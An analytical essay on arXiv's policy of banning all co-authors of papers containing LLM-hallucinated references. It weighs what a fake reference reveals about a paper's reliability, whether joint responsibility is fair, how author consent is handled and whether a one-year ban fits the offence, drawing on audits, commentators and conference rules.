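Dietterich wrote in his thread that when authors plainly haven't checked what an LLM produced, "this means we can't trust anything in the paper". He gave his reason to Nature: if they don't check simple things, "what else are they not checking for?"

The argument is that the authors skipped an easy check, that people who skip easy checks probably skip hard ones too, and that readers therefore can't trust any of the paper. The critics mostly attack the conclusion, but the step from easy checks to hard ones deserves more attention, because it is a claim about how researchers behave that hardly anyone has tested.

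### How a fake can get past authors who do check

Looking up a reference is easy. The physics blogger 4gravitons explains that in their old field, a database called INSPIRE updates automatically from arXiv and offers a ready-made citation for every paper. Authors who copy their references from it are unlikely to cite something that doesn't exist.

Some authors do check their references, though, and a fake gets in afterwards. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) described a friend who, rushing to meet a conference deadline, gave an LLM a complete and correct list of references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The LLM added a paper that didn't exist and listed the friend as an author alongside some renowned researchers. Gelman commented that one of his most influential papers had a major error in its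 second sentence because a copy editor had changed the text and he and his co-author didn't read the new version carefully.

Brett Duane gave a similar explanation for the dentistry paper that cited Cabanac's non-existent *Nature* article. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), he said that he and his co-authors had verified the references ChatGPT suggested, but that a corrupted one got in by accident during drafting.

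These authors still failed to read the final version, so Dietterich's description fits them. But they checked too early, which is a smaller fault than never checking. Raghu, another commenter on Jessica's post, thought such cases must be extremely rare and that most offenders simply ask an LLM to write text with references. He is probably right that such cases are the minority, but nobody seems to have counted them.

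### From careless references to careless research

David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University known for his work on research integrity, made Dietterich's argument at greater length to Grove. He called fake references an "easy screening mechanism for identifying poorly written and poorly edited articles". If authors can't be bothered to check their references, he asked, "how can we trust them to properly scrutinise their data?"

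Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher who has reported suspected fakes in education journals, said that citing such works shows "you're just throwing in references without reading the work". That is hard to dispute when the authors chose the reference themselves, since nobody can read a paper that doesn't exist. This matters to readers because references are supposed to show that authors have read and engaged with earlier research, as Fortune (2026) noted. However, Tay noted in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025) that people were carelessly copying references before LLMs existed.

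Vainker also thinks that fake references usually mean an LLM wrote much of the paper. He described the articles he has seen as polished, verbose and "totally empty of meaning". *LLM hallucinations in the wild* partly supports him, because it found more hallucinated references in arXiv papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. But such writing is now too common to identify a bad paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

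A reader of Jessica's post raised a different objection, suggesting that many researchers see citations as a formality. In health research, for example, authors routinely cite a study of how much harm a disease causes just to establish that the disease is bad. A researcher with that attitude might leave the references to a chatbot and then spend months checking the data. Rasmusen more or less recommends these priorities in the remark about page numbers.

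Jessica thinks authors who use LLMs for citations and leave no time to check the results either don't understand the errors LLMs make or "don't consider it a priority to get the facts right". She thinks the first is usually not true of machine-learning researchers. But her two options leave out authors who care a lot about some facts and very little about others.

### A worked example

How much a fake reference reveals about its authors depends on how often careful authors let one through. Some invented numbers make this clearer.

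Suppose that 10% of papers are careless throughout, meaning that their authors were as slack with the data and analysis as with the references. Suppose also that 30% of these careless papers contain a fake reference, compared with 0.5% of all other papers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a paper with a fake reference is careless throughout:

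(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.03 / 0.0345 ≈ 87%

If careful teams slip 5% of the time instead, the chance falls to 40%. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 imaginary papers.

| How often careful teams slip | Careless papers with a fake | Other papers with a fake | Chance that a paper with a fake is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 of 1,000 | 45 of 9,000 | 300 of 345, or 87% |
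| 5% | 300 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 300 of 750, or 40% |

Dietterich's inference looks sound in the first row. In the second, a fake reference still makes carelessness four times as likely as before, but most papers with fakes come from careful teams. The result also depends on how common carelessness is. If only 2% of papers were careless throughout, the 87% would drop to 55%.

The example also shows a limit of Sanders's screening mechanism. Of the 1,000 careless papers, 700 contain no fake reference. Finding no fake reference in a paper lowers the chance that it is careless only from 10% to about 7%, so a clean bibliography is weak evidence that the paper was prepared carefully.

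Several fake references are much stronger evidence against a paper than one. A careful author may end up with a single corrupted entry, but it is hard to see how she could end up with 18 out of 30. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found a paper like that in an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. But Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fakes. Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked what an AI tool gave them.

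### Whether papers with fake references have other faults

The real numbers are unknown. Researchers have put far more effort into counting fake references than into examining the papers that contain them.

The most relevant evidence comes from 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025 the rate of hallucinated references in these was 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. They consider this consistent with such references occurring alongside other quality problems. Moderators don't systematically audit bibliographies, but they may have noticed some of the fakes and rejected papers because of them, which would inflate the figure.

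If fake references were also 4.5 times as common in careless papers as in others, finding one would raise the chance of carelessness in the worked example from 10% to 33%, far below 87%. This estimate is very rough, because Zhao and colleagues counted references rather than papers, and moderators reject papers for many reasons besides carelessness.

Other findings in the same audit count against Dietterich's inference. The researchers estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent references got past arXiv's moderators. Most affected papers had only a few fake references. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched no known work rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half did rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues describe the fakes as sparsely embedded in "(seemingly) legitimate papers", though they didn't examine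 whether the research in those papers was sound.

İlter found more clustering in his 50 survey papers. The two papers with most of the fabricated references also had many other problems in their bibliographies. One had the most wrong identifiers of any paper, and the other had the most titles that only partly matched a real work. However, some of those partial matches were the fabricated references themselves. İlter also looked only at references, so his study can't show whether the text was careless too.

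Peer reviewers have approved many papers with fake references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 such papers at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that organisers of one of these conferences in 2026 found fake references in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Reviewers evidently thought the research was good enough. They probably hadn't noticed the fakes, since 76.7% of the reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed don't check references thoroughly. But reviewers rarely repeat the experiments either, so their approval is only modest evidence that the rest of a paper is reliable.

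Paper mills are another possible link between fake references and untrustworthy papers. Dietterich told Nature that some of the AI-generated content on arXiv comes from them, and a reader has good reason to distrust everything in a paper that its named authors bought. Topaz said that the fakes his team found were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, where others have observed paper mills and less rigorous reviewing. But his team audited only open-access papers, and could not determine whether the fakes came from paper mills, deliberate misconduct or uncritical use of AI, as Practical Neurology noted. Naddaf and Quill also say it is unclear how much fabricated papers contribute.

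Later retractions would be a useful test, but it is too early for one. When Topaz and his colleagues carried out their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers. Two older kinds of warning sign offer a partial comparison:

- **Citing retracted work.** *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) covers biomedical papers. Leaving out reviews, 0.35% of those that cited one retracted paper were later retracted themselves, compared with 0.036% of those that cited none. Within the same journal and year, citing retracted work roughly tripled the odds.
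- **Contradictions in the text.** Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, had three scientists look for contradictory statements in 50 retracted and 50 unretracted reports without knowing which were which. They found 348 in the retracted reports and 131 in the others.

Both suggest that papers with visible faults are more likely to have deeper ones. But the great majority of papers citing retracted work were never retracted, and a contradiction in a trial report may concern the results themselves, whereas a bad reference usually doesn't.

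Chris Graf, the research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that in the publisher's investigations, hallucinated references more often than not reflected broader problems with the content. In other cases, authors could document where the error came from, such as a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper was reliable. His experience supports Dietterich's view, although publishers probably investigate the worst cases first.

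### Whether a correct discovery survives

Rasmusen argues that a referencing mistake matters little if the discovery is correct. A bad reference can't make a true result false, but readers of a new preprint usually don't know whether its result is true.

How much this matters depends on the kind of paper. A mathematician can follow a proof line by line, and a programmer can run published code, without trusting the authors. Nobody can check measurements this way if the laboratory hasn't released its data. "Can't trust anything" is therefore reasonable if it means readers shouldn't take the authors' word for anything, but too strong if it means nothing in the paper is any good.

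Sanders wants journals to retract such papers even if the fakes were unintentional. He considers it "untenable" to object that the major conclusions are unaffected, because the trust readers need has been "irreparably undermined". Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, also favour retraction, partly because it might make authors check their references more carefully.

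The NeurIPS board took the opposite view after GPTZero's findings in January, saying that incorrect references from LLMs don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Jessica objected that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so conferences should treat a hallucinated reference like a hallucinated experimental result.

David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the fake citation. He and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University have argued that references can serve as the data in literature reviews and studies of citations, so inventing them amounts to fabricating data. Topaz would also retract a paper if the fake references are central to its conclusions, but thinks a correction may be more proportionate for one or two incidental ones.

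Resnik's test is a good way to decide whether a paper's argument still holds, but it doesn't fully answer Sanders. A fake reference in an introduction can be irrelevant to the results and still give readers a reason to doubt that the authors checked their data. But Sanders goes too far with "irreparably", because Graf's cases show that authors can sometimes restore trust by documenting what went wrong.

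### Which error does more harm

Rasmusen shares Miller's view that misrepresenting a real source is worse than citing a fake one, and the view has a good deal of support. Hosseini calls inaccurate and biased citations the "bigger and more important problem", and they are far more common than fake ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* reports that 12.7% of citations misstate their source in one group of studies and 21.5% in another, with major errors in 6.1% and 10.5%. Zhao and colleagues estimated that only 0.27% of references in biomedical papers were hallucinated in August 2025.

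Miller's claim that fake references don't damage the literature is less convincing. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* points out that other researchers may copy them or waste time looking for them. Fakes also become harder to spot as they spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references in Google Scholar that match no real publication but already appear in other papers, so an author who searches for such a title may find what looks like confirmation that it exists.

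But Dietterich's inference requires only that fake references be more common among careless authors than careful ones, even if they aren't especially harmful. Misrepresented sources are too common to be a good sign of carelessness. Even at the lower rate of 12.7%, a medical paper with 30 citations would misstate about four of its sources on average. A fake reference probably does less damage than a misrepresented source, but it is rare enough to justify a closer look at the rest of the paper.

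## Whether every co-author should be punished

A fake reference can be a good reason to distrust a paper, but it doesn't show which author was careless. In a team of ten, one or two people usually put the bibliography together, but under arXiv's principle of joint responsibility all ten can lose the right to submit.

The critics mainly object that people deserve punishment only for what they could have prevented. Coelho thinks it is bad to punish all authors for something they may not control, even if the thing itself is also bad.

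### What some co-authors can't judge

Miller gave the best-known example in a post on X, which Wilkins quoted. Miller asked what happens if one author doesn't know the language of a citation, or doesn't understand its technical material, but a co-author does.

Coelho wrote that in some fields, a paper may take less than a year of one person's work and have two or three authors who know all of it. In others, it can take more than ten years of work and have 20 to 30 authors, several of whom were never active at the same time. On big life-science papers, he wrote, some authors can't judge everything even in principle. He considered this the point of collaborating, because the authors share expertise as well as work.

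Kovanovic made a similar argument in ScienceAlert. He wrote that many papers now have four or five authors, and in extreme cases hundreds, and that each author works on their own specialty and trusts their colleagues to do the same.

Coelho also worried about junior researchers, and asked whether one whose contribution breaks the rule could ever again be a normal co-author on an arXiv preprint. She probably could, since arXiv typically lifts the peer-review condition eventually. But the condition could still do her a lot of harm. If it covers every paper with her name on it, as Coelho assumes, her colleagues can't post a joint preprint until a journal or conference has accepted it, and some may prefer to work with someone else.

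### Whether checking a reference takes expertise

Miller's example is convincing about checking what a source says, but much less so about checking whether it exists. Suppose a paper cites a Japanese article with a DOI. A co-author who reads no Japanese can paste the DOI into a browser, see whether it leads to a publisher's page, and compare the names, the year and the characters of the title. If the entry has no DOI, she can search for the title in CiNii, a Japanese database of scholarly works. She doesn't have to understand the subject to do either. Sanders told Grove that checking references is "so easy nowadays", and one of Grove's readers, who had never worried about leaving out DOIs, now sees their benefit for such checks.

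Some references are harder to check. Authors often give a foreign title only in English translation, and a search for the translation may find nothing. 4gravitons mentions manuscripts in preparation and personal communications, which a co-author can confirm only by asking the colleague who supplied them. But a moderator would have the same difficulty, and could hardly call such a reference incontrovertibly fake. If a moderator can prove that a work doesn't exist, a co-author could usually have discovered this with the same search. This seems to me the best reply to Miller's example, because arXiv couldn't punish him for most of the references he couldn't check.

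The check has to be a real search, though. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* quotes an author of such a paper, who said he had asked ChatGPT to make sure the references had no problems, and that this had caused issues.

Even a careful co-author can't prevent a late change. Suppose five authors check and approve a draft on Monday. On Wednesday one of them asks an LLM to tidy the bibliography, and it adds a paper that doesn't exist. That author submits the result without looking at it. Miller told Grove that economics papers usually go back and forth between many co-authors several times, so errors can get in.

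The other four authors in this example have done what most journals would want. INFORMS's *Authorship & Contributor Roles*, the guidelines of a scholarly society for operations research, calls for authors to approve a manuscript before submitting it and again before submitting a substantially revised version. Few people would consider tidying a bibliography a substantial revision. All four could still be banned, and the critics are right to object to that.

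### What checking costs, and how great the risk is

Miller also complained about the cost, since some authors' time is very expensive. If a paper has 40 references and each takes a minute to look up, one author needs 40 minutes, or less with software. Such software raises too many false alarms to prove misconduct. But at the rate Claude Opus 4.7 raised them in the test by Kim and colleagues, the author would have only about six of the 40 references to look up by hand, though she would still miss the occasional fake.

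The risk of not checking depends on how many papers an author signs. In early 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference, according to the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and his colleagues. If every paper has this chance, and the papers are independent of one another, the chance that an author with *n* papers is on at least one with a fake is:

1 − (276/277)ⁿ

For four papers a year this comes to 1.4%, and for 40 papers to 13%.

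The rate may be higher in computer science. Jessica quoted NeurIPS's statement on GPTZero's findings, in which the conference referred to 1.1% of papers having at least one incorrect reference due to LLMs. The table shows the yearly risk at both rates.

| Papers a year | At 1 in 277 (biomedicine) | At 1.1% (NeurIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| 40 | 13% | 36% |

These are the chances of being on a paper with a fake. The chance of a ban is lower, because arXiv has to find the fake and prove its case. Neither rate comes from arXiv as a whole. A real author's papers also aren't independent. If the same careless student prepares many of a professor's bibliographies, the fakes will cluster, so the professor will have more years with none and a few with several. The calculation also assumes that the author checks nothing himself.

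Most of an author's risk comes from joint responsibility. Suppose each paper has five authors who take turns preparing the bibliography. An author of 40 papers prepares eight of the bibliographies, and the chance that at least one of those eight contains a fake reference is 2.9%. The rest of his 13% risk comes from bibliographies that his colleagues prepared.

He could remove most of it by checking all 40 bibliographies, which would take about 27 hours a year at a minute per reference. An author with four papers would need less than three hours. That is a reasonable amount of work to expect from someone who signs a paper. If a team saves time by having one person check the final version, the others risk their own access to arXiv by relying on that person.

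### The case for punishing everyone

The political economist Scott Gehlbach believes that everyone who signs a paper vouches for all of it. In a blog post, *On arXiv, LLMs, and What It Means to Put Your Name on a Paper*, he wrote that his rule has always been to verify "every claim, every number, every proof". If a co-author drafts a section, he reads every sentence, even if this takes days. He runs the code that a graduate student wrote, works through a junior colleague's proof, and reads the papers that someone else cited. He argues that arXiv's policy changes nothing for people who already work like this, and that those who find it unreasonable should ask themselves hard questions about their earlier papers.

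Gehlbach's rule would catch most fake references, but it would also make the papers Coelho describes nearly impossible, because no co-author can verify everything in them. A biologist who can't follow her colleague's statistics hasn't necessarily done anything wrong by publishing with him.

A more modest argument is that shared credit should bring shared blame. A co-author puts the paper on her CV and benefits when others cite it, even for parts she didn't write, so she can't fairly disown those parts if they turn out to be bad. But authors don't share credit equally. Coelho notes that in the life sciences the corresponding author, who handles contact with the journal and readers, gets more credit. He lists his first- and last-author papers separately on his own CV. If blame should follow credit, the lead and senior authors deserve more of it than someone in the middle of a list of 25.

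Joint responsibility also gives senior authors a reason to supervise. Michael Saxon gives the example of an adviser who receives a section that a student hasn't checked. If arXiv banned only the student, the adviser would lose little by skimming the draft, even if he had set the deadline that made the student rush. If he could lose his own access, he would have good reason to look up the references, or to make everyone in his group do so before submitting, which could protect dozens of later papers.

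This works less well for students, who can't make their professors check anything. They may also have more to lose from a ban, if they need preprints to find their next job. Sholto David, who investigates research misconduct, told Grove that sanctions risk catching people out in a way that seems unfair, "especially to students", though he thought arXiv's policy reasonable at first glance. If a ban on a professor covers every paper with his name on it, it will also delay students who had nothing to do with the offending paper.

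The most practical argument for joint responsibility is that arXiv usually can't tell who added a reference. If arXiv banned only the person responsible, a team could blame whichever member had the least to lose. This would especially help paper mill customers, since someone who had bought a place on the author list could truthfully say he had never worked on the bibliography.

It therefore makes sense for arXiv to suspect every co-author at first. But suspicion is a reason to make authors explain themselves, and an author with a good explanation should not be punished. The four colleagues who approved Monday's draft could show arXiv the version they had checked and the accompanying emails. Neither Dietterich's posts nor Sigurðsson's answers make clear whether this evidence would win an appeal.

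### Trust between collaborators and the idea of a guarantor

The philosopher John Hardwig wrote about the underlying problem long before LLMs. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or had all the expertise it required. He concluded that either people can know things without personally having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any one member. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he argued that scientists must rely on their collaborators' honesty and competence, and that reforms can reduce this reliance but never remove it.

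Hardwig's argument counts against Gehlbach's rule, at least for large teams. It gives Miller less support, because it concerns evidence that a collaborator can't realistically assess, whereas anyone can look up a reference. A physicist who has to trust a colleague's calibration of a detector can still check whether a cited paper exists.

The best-known written standard for authorship, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), allows for this kind of trust. The committee expects each author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Editage's *Is it ethical to add additional authors to a manuscript* cites the final-approval requirement in discussing a researcher whose collaborators added a student as an author without asking.

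Although "accountable for all aspects" resembles arXiv's clause, the ICMJE explains it as a duty to make sure someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity. It also expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part, and to trust their colleagues' integrity. A doctor who relied on a colleague for the Japanese references, approved the final version and helped to correct the paper once the fake was discovered could have met all these expectations, but arXiv's rule could still get her banned for a year.

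Publishers also often describe responsibility in broad terms. Ubiquity Press excludes AI tools from authorship because nobody can hold them accountable for all aspects of the work. In an editorial for the *Journal of Science Communication*, Joubert and Riedlinger reminded authors that the people named on a submission are responsible for its accuracy and integrity. Both positions would allow different penalties for different co-authors.

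In *When Authorship Fails*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that papers list what each contributor had done and name one or more guarantors, who would answer for the whole paper. Many journals now publish contributions using CRediT, a system of 14 roles such as software, supervision and writing the original draft. None of the roles is specifically for references, so a CRediT statement may not show who added a fake reference.

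Teams could decide among themselves who checks the references. The University of Auckland's *Authorship and Publication Guidelines* recommend a framework, agreed in advance, that covers who will draft and finalise the manuscript. Teams could add one line to it naming who will check the references.

arXiv could adapt the idea by asking each team to name a guarantor when it submits. If the paper turned out to contain a fake reference, the guarantor would face the ban, together with anyone known to have added it, and the other authors would get a warning. The obvious danger is that professors would volunteer their students for the job, while paper mills would name somebody disposable. arXiv could require the guarantor to be an established author, and keep joint responsibility for teams that don't name one. This would preserve most of the pressure on senior authors to supervise, and spare the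 person who prepared samples in the second year.

### People listed without their consent

Kontorovich began his question about being banned for a stranger's paper by asking Dietterich how arXiv can tell whether authors agreed to be listed. The Decoder also reported that some researchers worried about abuse through falsely listed co-authors.

Researchers are sometimes named as authors without their knowledge, at least in dubious journals. 机器之心 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, described a Times Higher Education investigation in *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* ("A vile scam: AI junk papers add big names as authors"). Alan Said, a computer science professor at the University of Gothenburg, got a Google Scholar alert about a new paper under his name that he hadn't written. After he complained, the journal replaced his name with someone else's, and two days later it changed the name again. A related journal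 had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell. Retraction Watch's *Publisher demands $500 from impersonated author to retract paper* reported that a journal had put the name of Laertis Ikonomou of the University at Buffalo on a commentary he had never seen. The journal first demanded a fee to remove the commentary, then put a different name on it.

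Sigurðsson answered Kontorovich's question in his July interview with CERN Courier. He said that joint responsibility applies only when everyone listed has consented. Kontorovich should therefore not be penalized if a stranger adds his name to a paper. Sigurðsson called adding an author without their knowledge "a major academic misconduct" that would generally lead arXiv to refer the case to the relevant institutions.

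Read literally, the answer would let four careless authors escape joint responsibility by listing a fifth person without asking, though arXiv presumably means to excuse only that person. An author who agreed to be listed also has a motive to deny it once a ban is likely, but emails about the draft would usually show whether they agreed.

arXiv's own procedures leave much of this to others. According to its page *Authority Records*, the submitter must make sure that all co-authors have consented, and arXiv doesn't adjudicate authorship disputes. It directs people with concerns to the submitter's institution, whose findings an official there can send to arXiv. Someone whose name was falsified can also write to arXiv's user support with a full explanation, but can't use this route for an ordinary quarrel over authorship. Journals have similar arrangements, and Cambridge University Press' *Authorship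 and contributorship* mentions referring disputes to institutions or seeking advice from the Committee on Publication Ethics. But an institution may be slow, and a submitter who invents co-authors may not have a real one. It is unclear whether arXiv would hold off on a ban in the meantime.

Herrera's proposal to have co-authors confirm their authorship would deal with the problem earlier. arXiv already has part of such a process. When someone submits a paper, arXiv sends them a password for it, and co-authors who receive the password can use it to register as authors. arXiv recommends this but doesn't require it.

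A compulsory version would delay some papers, because one co-author on holiday could hold up the rest. A cheat could also invent email addresses and confirm on everyone's behalf. But it would be much harder to add a famous name without that person's knowledge, especially if arXiv sent requests to addresses it already had. If authors had to confirm the exact file about to go online, they could also check late changes. The four colleagues in the earlier example would get a last chance to look at Wednesday's bibliography, and arXiv would have a much better case for holding them responsible if they confirmed the file without reading it.

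### Collaborations of thousands

In July, Sigurðsson gave a serious answer to Colmez's joke about very long author lists. He told CERN Courier that arXiv would rely on the collaboration to identify the member who had posted without clearance and to impose the main penalty, rather than suspend a team of thousands. arXiv would flag that person for closer inspection and might also suspend them.

He was speaking from experience. In several cases, a member of a collaboration submitted a manuscript to arXiv without taking it through the collaboration's internal process. In others, outsiders listed a collaboration without telling it.

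The exception is sensible, since a single bad reference could otherwise keep much of a field off arXiv for a year. But it covers a member who posts a paper without the collaboration's clearance. Sigurðsson's answer doesn't cover a fake reference that gets through the internal process in a paper thousands of people have nominally approved.

He also didn't say how large a team must be to get this treatment. Kovanovic's hundreds of authors might qualify and Coelho's 20 to 30 probably wouldn't, though a member of either team may know just as little about the bibliography. Size matters less than whether a team has a procedure for approving papers and can identify who broke it. A biology group of 25 that meets both conditions could reasonably ask arXiv for the same arrangement.

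## Whether the penalty fits the offence

An author who personally put a fake reference in a paper can still object that the penalty is too heavy. The ban and the peer-review condition raise different questions. Much of the anger in May was about the condition, because Dietterich didn't say when it would end.

### The "lifetime ban"

Wilkins reported that Ambrogioni appeared to see the penalty as a de facto "lifetime ban" from publishing. If he meant that literally, he was wrong, because arXiv can't stop anyone from publishing in a journal. The argument is much stronger when it is about preprints, as Buchanan's was on Economist Writing Every Day.

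A preprint is useful mainly because it comes out early. Other researchers can read a result months before a journal accepts it, and the authors get a public record of when they had it. An author under the condition loses both advantages. By the time she can post her paper, it will soon be published anyway, so arXiv adds little beyond a free copy where people look.

A preprint's date can matter a great deal. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors post preprints of the papers they submit, partly to give them "the date-stamp of a public preprint". Under its handbook, a paper that appeared online after 1 March 2026 generally couldn't count against a submission to that year's conference, but an earlier one could, even if it was only on arXiv. Suppose two teams reach the same result in January. One posts it immediately, while the other is under the condition and has to wait for a conference to accept its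 paper. Reviewers can hold the first team's preprint against the second team.

The second team could protect itself by posting its paper elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, founder of a company that uses AI to help researchers with peer review, told Nature that banned researchers "will still do research, just elsewhere". She was criticising the ban, and Dietterich replied that her point didn't justify allowing irresponsible research on arXiv. But being able to post elsewhere also makes the penalty less severe than Ambrogioni feared, though it doesn't help much in fields where, as 4gravitons put it, almost everyone posts to the same website. A paper on a lesser-known server still gets a posting date, but fewer people will see it.

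### What arXiv said in July

Sigurðsson described the penalty differently ten weeks later.

| | Dietterich, May | Sigurðsson in CERN Courier, July |
|---|---|---|
| How does the ban end? | After one year | After one year, the author "can request reinstatement" |
| Who faces the peer-review condition? | Every banned author | Authors "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension |
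| How long does the condition last? | Not stated | Typically until the author has submitted three peer-reviewed papers |

Sigurðsson was probably explaining the existing rule when he said how long the condition lasts. Dietterich hadn't called the condition permanent, and 4gravitons had already described it in May as a kind of "probation". arXiv's moderation rules also include a requirement that some authors "establish a conventional publication record", which sounds like something an author can complete.

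However, he softened the rule on who faces the condition. Dietterich had stated it as a requirement that follows the ban, with no exceptions. arXiv may always have intended to allow exceptions, but authors couldn't have known that from the thread. Sigurðsson could also have reassured people earlier that the condition normally ends, but the reply to critics that Buchanan quoted didn't mention this.

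The July version may be stricter in one respect. Dietterich's wording suggests that authors get their access back automatically after a year, whereas Sigurðsson said they can ask for it back. He didn't say whether arXiv ever refuses such requests.

He also didn't say which reasons lead to the condition, when arXiv would ask for more than three papers, or whether papers that a journal accepted during the ban would count towards the three. The answer to the last question makes a big difference to how long an author would have to go without posting preprints. The table shows this time, counted from the start of the ban, assuming that journals or conferences accept her papers at a steady rate and that arXiv reinstates her promptly.

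| Papers accepted per year | If only papers accepted after the ban count | If papers accepted during the ban count too |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1½ years | Just over 1 year |
| 3 | 2 years | Just over 1 year |
| 1 | 4 years | 3 years |

The condition is mild for a prolific computer scientist but harsh for a mathematician who publishes one long paper a year. For a doctoral student, four years could be most of the degree. It seems odd that a rule meant to stop people from submitting too much junk is hardest on those who write the least. arXiv could fix this by ending the condition after three papers or two years, whichever comes first.

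### How severe the penalty should be

Miller told Grove that listing a hallucinated reference was the "equivalent of doing 3mph above the speed limit". He thought it deserved a speeding ticket and not the death penalty.

The comparison with speeding tickets supports only part of what Miller wanted. Police can fine a driver who didn't mean to speed and hasn't hurt anyone, so a penalty doesn't require bad intent. A driver who collects enough tickets may lose his licence for a while, which is the closest equivalent to a one-year ban from arXiv. The comparison therefore supports a small penalty for a first offence and a suspension for repeat offenders. "Death penalty" was always an exaggeration, but it made more sense in June, when Miller had no assurance from arXiv that the condition would end.

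Vainker, by contrast, told Grove that a one-year ban "should be an absolute minimum" and was "lenient, if anything". He argued that retractions were enough of a punishment when everyone in a field knew each other and reputations mattered, but he wasn't sure that many authors still feared getting caught. He and Miller disagree about the penalty largely because Miller has in mind a mistake by a competent scholar, while Vainker is thinking of a paper that its authors hardly wrote.

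Others were less certain. Sholto David worried that sanctions would catch students unfairly, but he also thought the current situation inadequate because people with long records of manipulating data can keep publishing bad science. He told Grove that if arXiv's policy "turns out to be effective", others could perhaps adopt it too. Achal Agrawal, founder of the research-integrity group India Research Watch, called punishments "short-term and unsustainable solutions" but considered them necessary, even if sometimes unfair, until institutions stop rewarding researchers for quantity.

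A two-strike rule would be a compromise. arXiv would reject the first offending paper and warn its authors, then ban them if they submitted another. Its general enforcement policy is already somewhat similar, because the response to a breach depends partly on whether it is part of a pattern.

A two-strike rule might do arXiv little harm. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature he had "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of the AI slop. If one of them planned to submit ten bad papers and arXiv caught every one it received, a one-strike rule would prevent nine and a two-strike rule eight. The two-strike rule would also spare an author who slips only once. It would therefore do almost as much as a one-strike rule to meet Sigurðsson's aim of stopping bad actors from trying repeatedly.

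The rule would work less well against paper mills, since each new customer could have no previous offence. Some authors caught for the first time will also have offended before undetected. And everyone would know that a first offence carried no penalty, which would weaken the deterrent that Dietterich told Nature he wanted.

### Intent, and errors that bring no ban

Sanders told Grove that hallucinated references might be misconduct in themselves if they are repeated and show "intentionality or recklessness". Intent could differ a great deal among the people who break arXiv's rule:

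- One author has an LLM format a correct bibliography, and it adds a fake that she doesn't notice.
- Another asks a chatbot for 30 references and pastes them in without looking up any of them.
- A third buys a place on a paper that he knows a paper mill produced.

Under Dietterich's wording, all three get the same one-year penalty. That seems too long for the first author, reasonable for the second and too short for the third. The best reason for a fixed penalty is that a moderator can't always tell from the paper which kind of author wrote it. But the number of fakes gives some indication, and authors can explain the rest on appeal.

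The peer-review condition could make up for some of this, since Sigurðsson said it depends on the reason for the suspension. If arXiv imposed the condition on the third author but not the first, their penalties would differ considerably. He gave no examples, so it isn't clear that arXiv uses the condition this way.

In ScienceAlert, Kovanovic called the penalty "drastic" and pointed out that arXiv has no equivalent ban for pushing discredited theories, using poor evidence or making illogical arguments. Any of these could mislead readers more than a fake reference in an introduction.

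arXiv has a good reason not to ban people for their theories, because experts disagree about which ones are discredited, and some unpopular theories turn out to be right. A fake reference isn't a scientific opinion that anyone needs the freedom to express. arXiv can also reject poor papers, and can suspend people who repeatedly submit inappropriate material.

Invented data are a more awkward comparison, because arXiv can punish authors for those too, but its public rules set no fixed penalty. An author who fakes an experiment by hand can't know the penalty in advance, while one who overlooks a reference made up by a chatbot can expect a one-year ban. Valeri Kremnev, who co-founded an AI startup, also noticed that the rule was selective, but he wanted arXiv to punish more people. "Why only AI hallucinations, folks?" he asked in a post quoted by Nature.

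### Conferences and journals

AI conferences usually punish the paper. ICLR, one of the largest, considers hallucinated references a violation of its Code of Ethics and rejects papers that contain them. For its 2026 conference, it used AI-text detectors to choose which papers to examine more closely, but promised to act only if an area chair, who oversees reviewing, found concrete evidence. Reviewers who put hallucinated references in their reviews could have their own submissions rejected.

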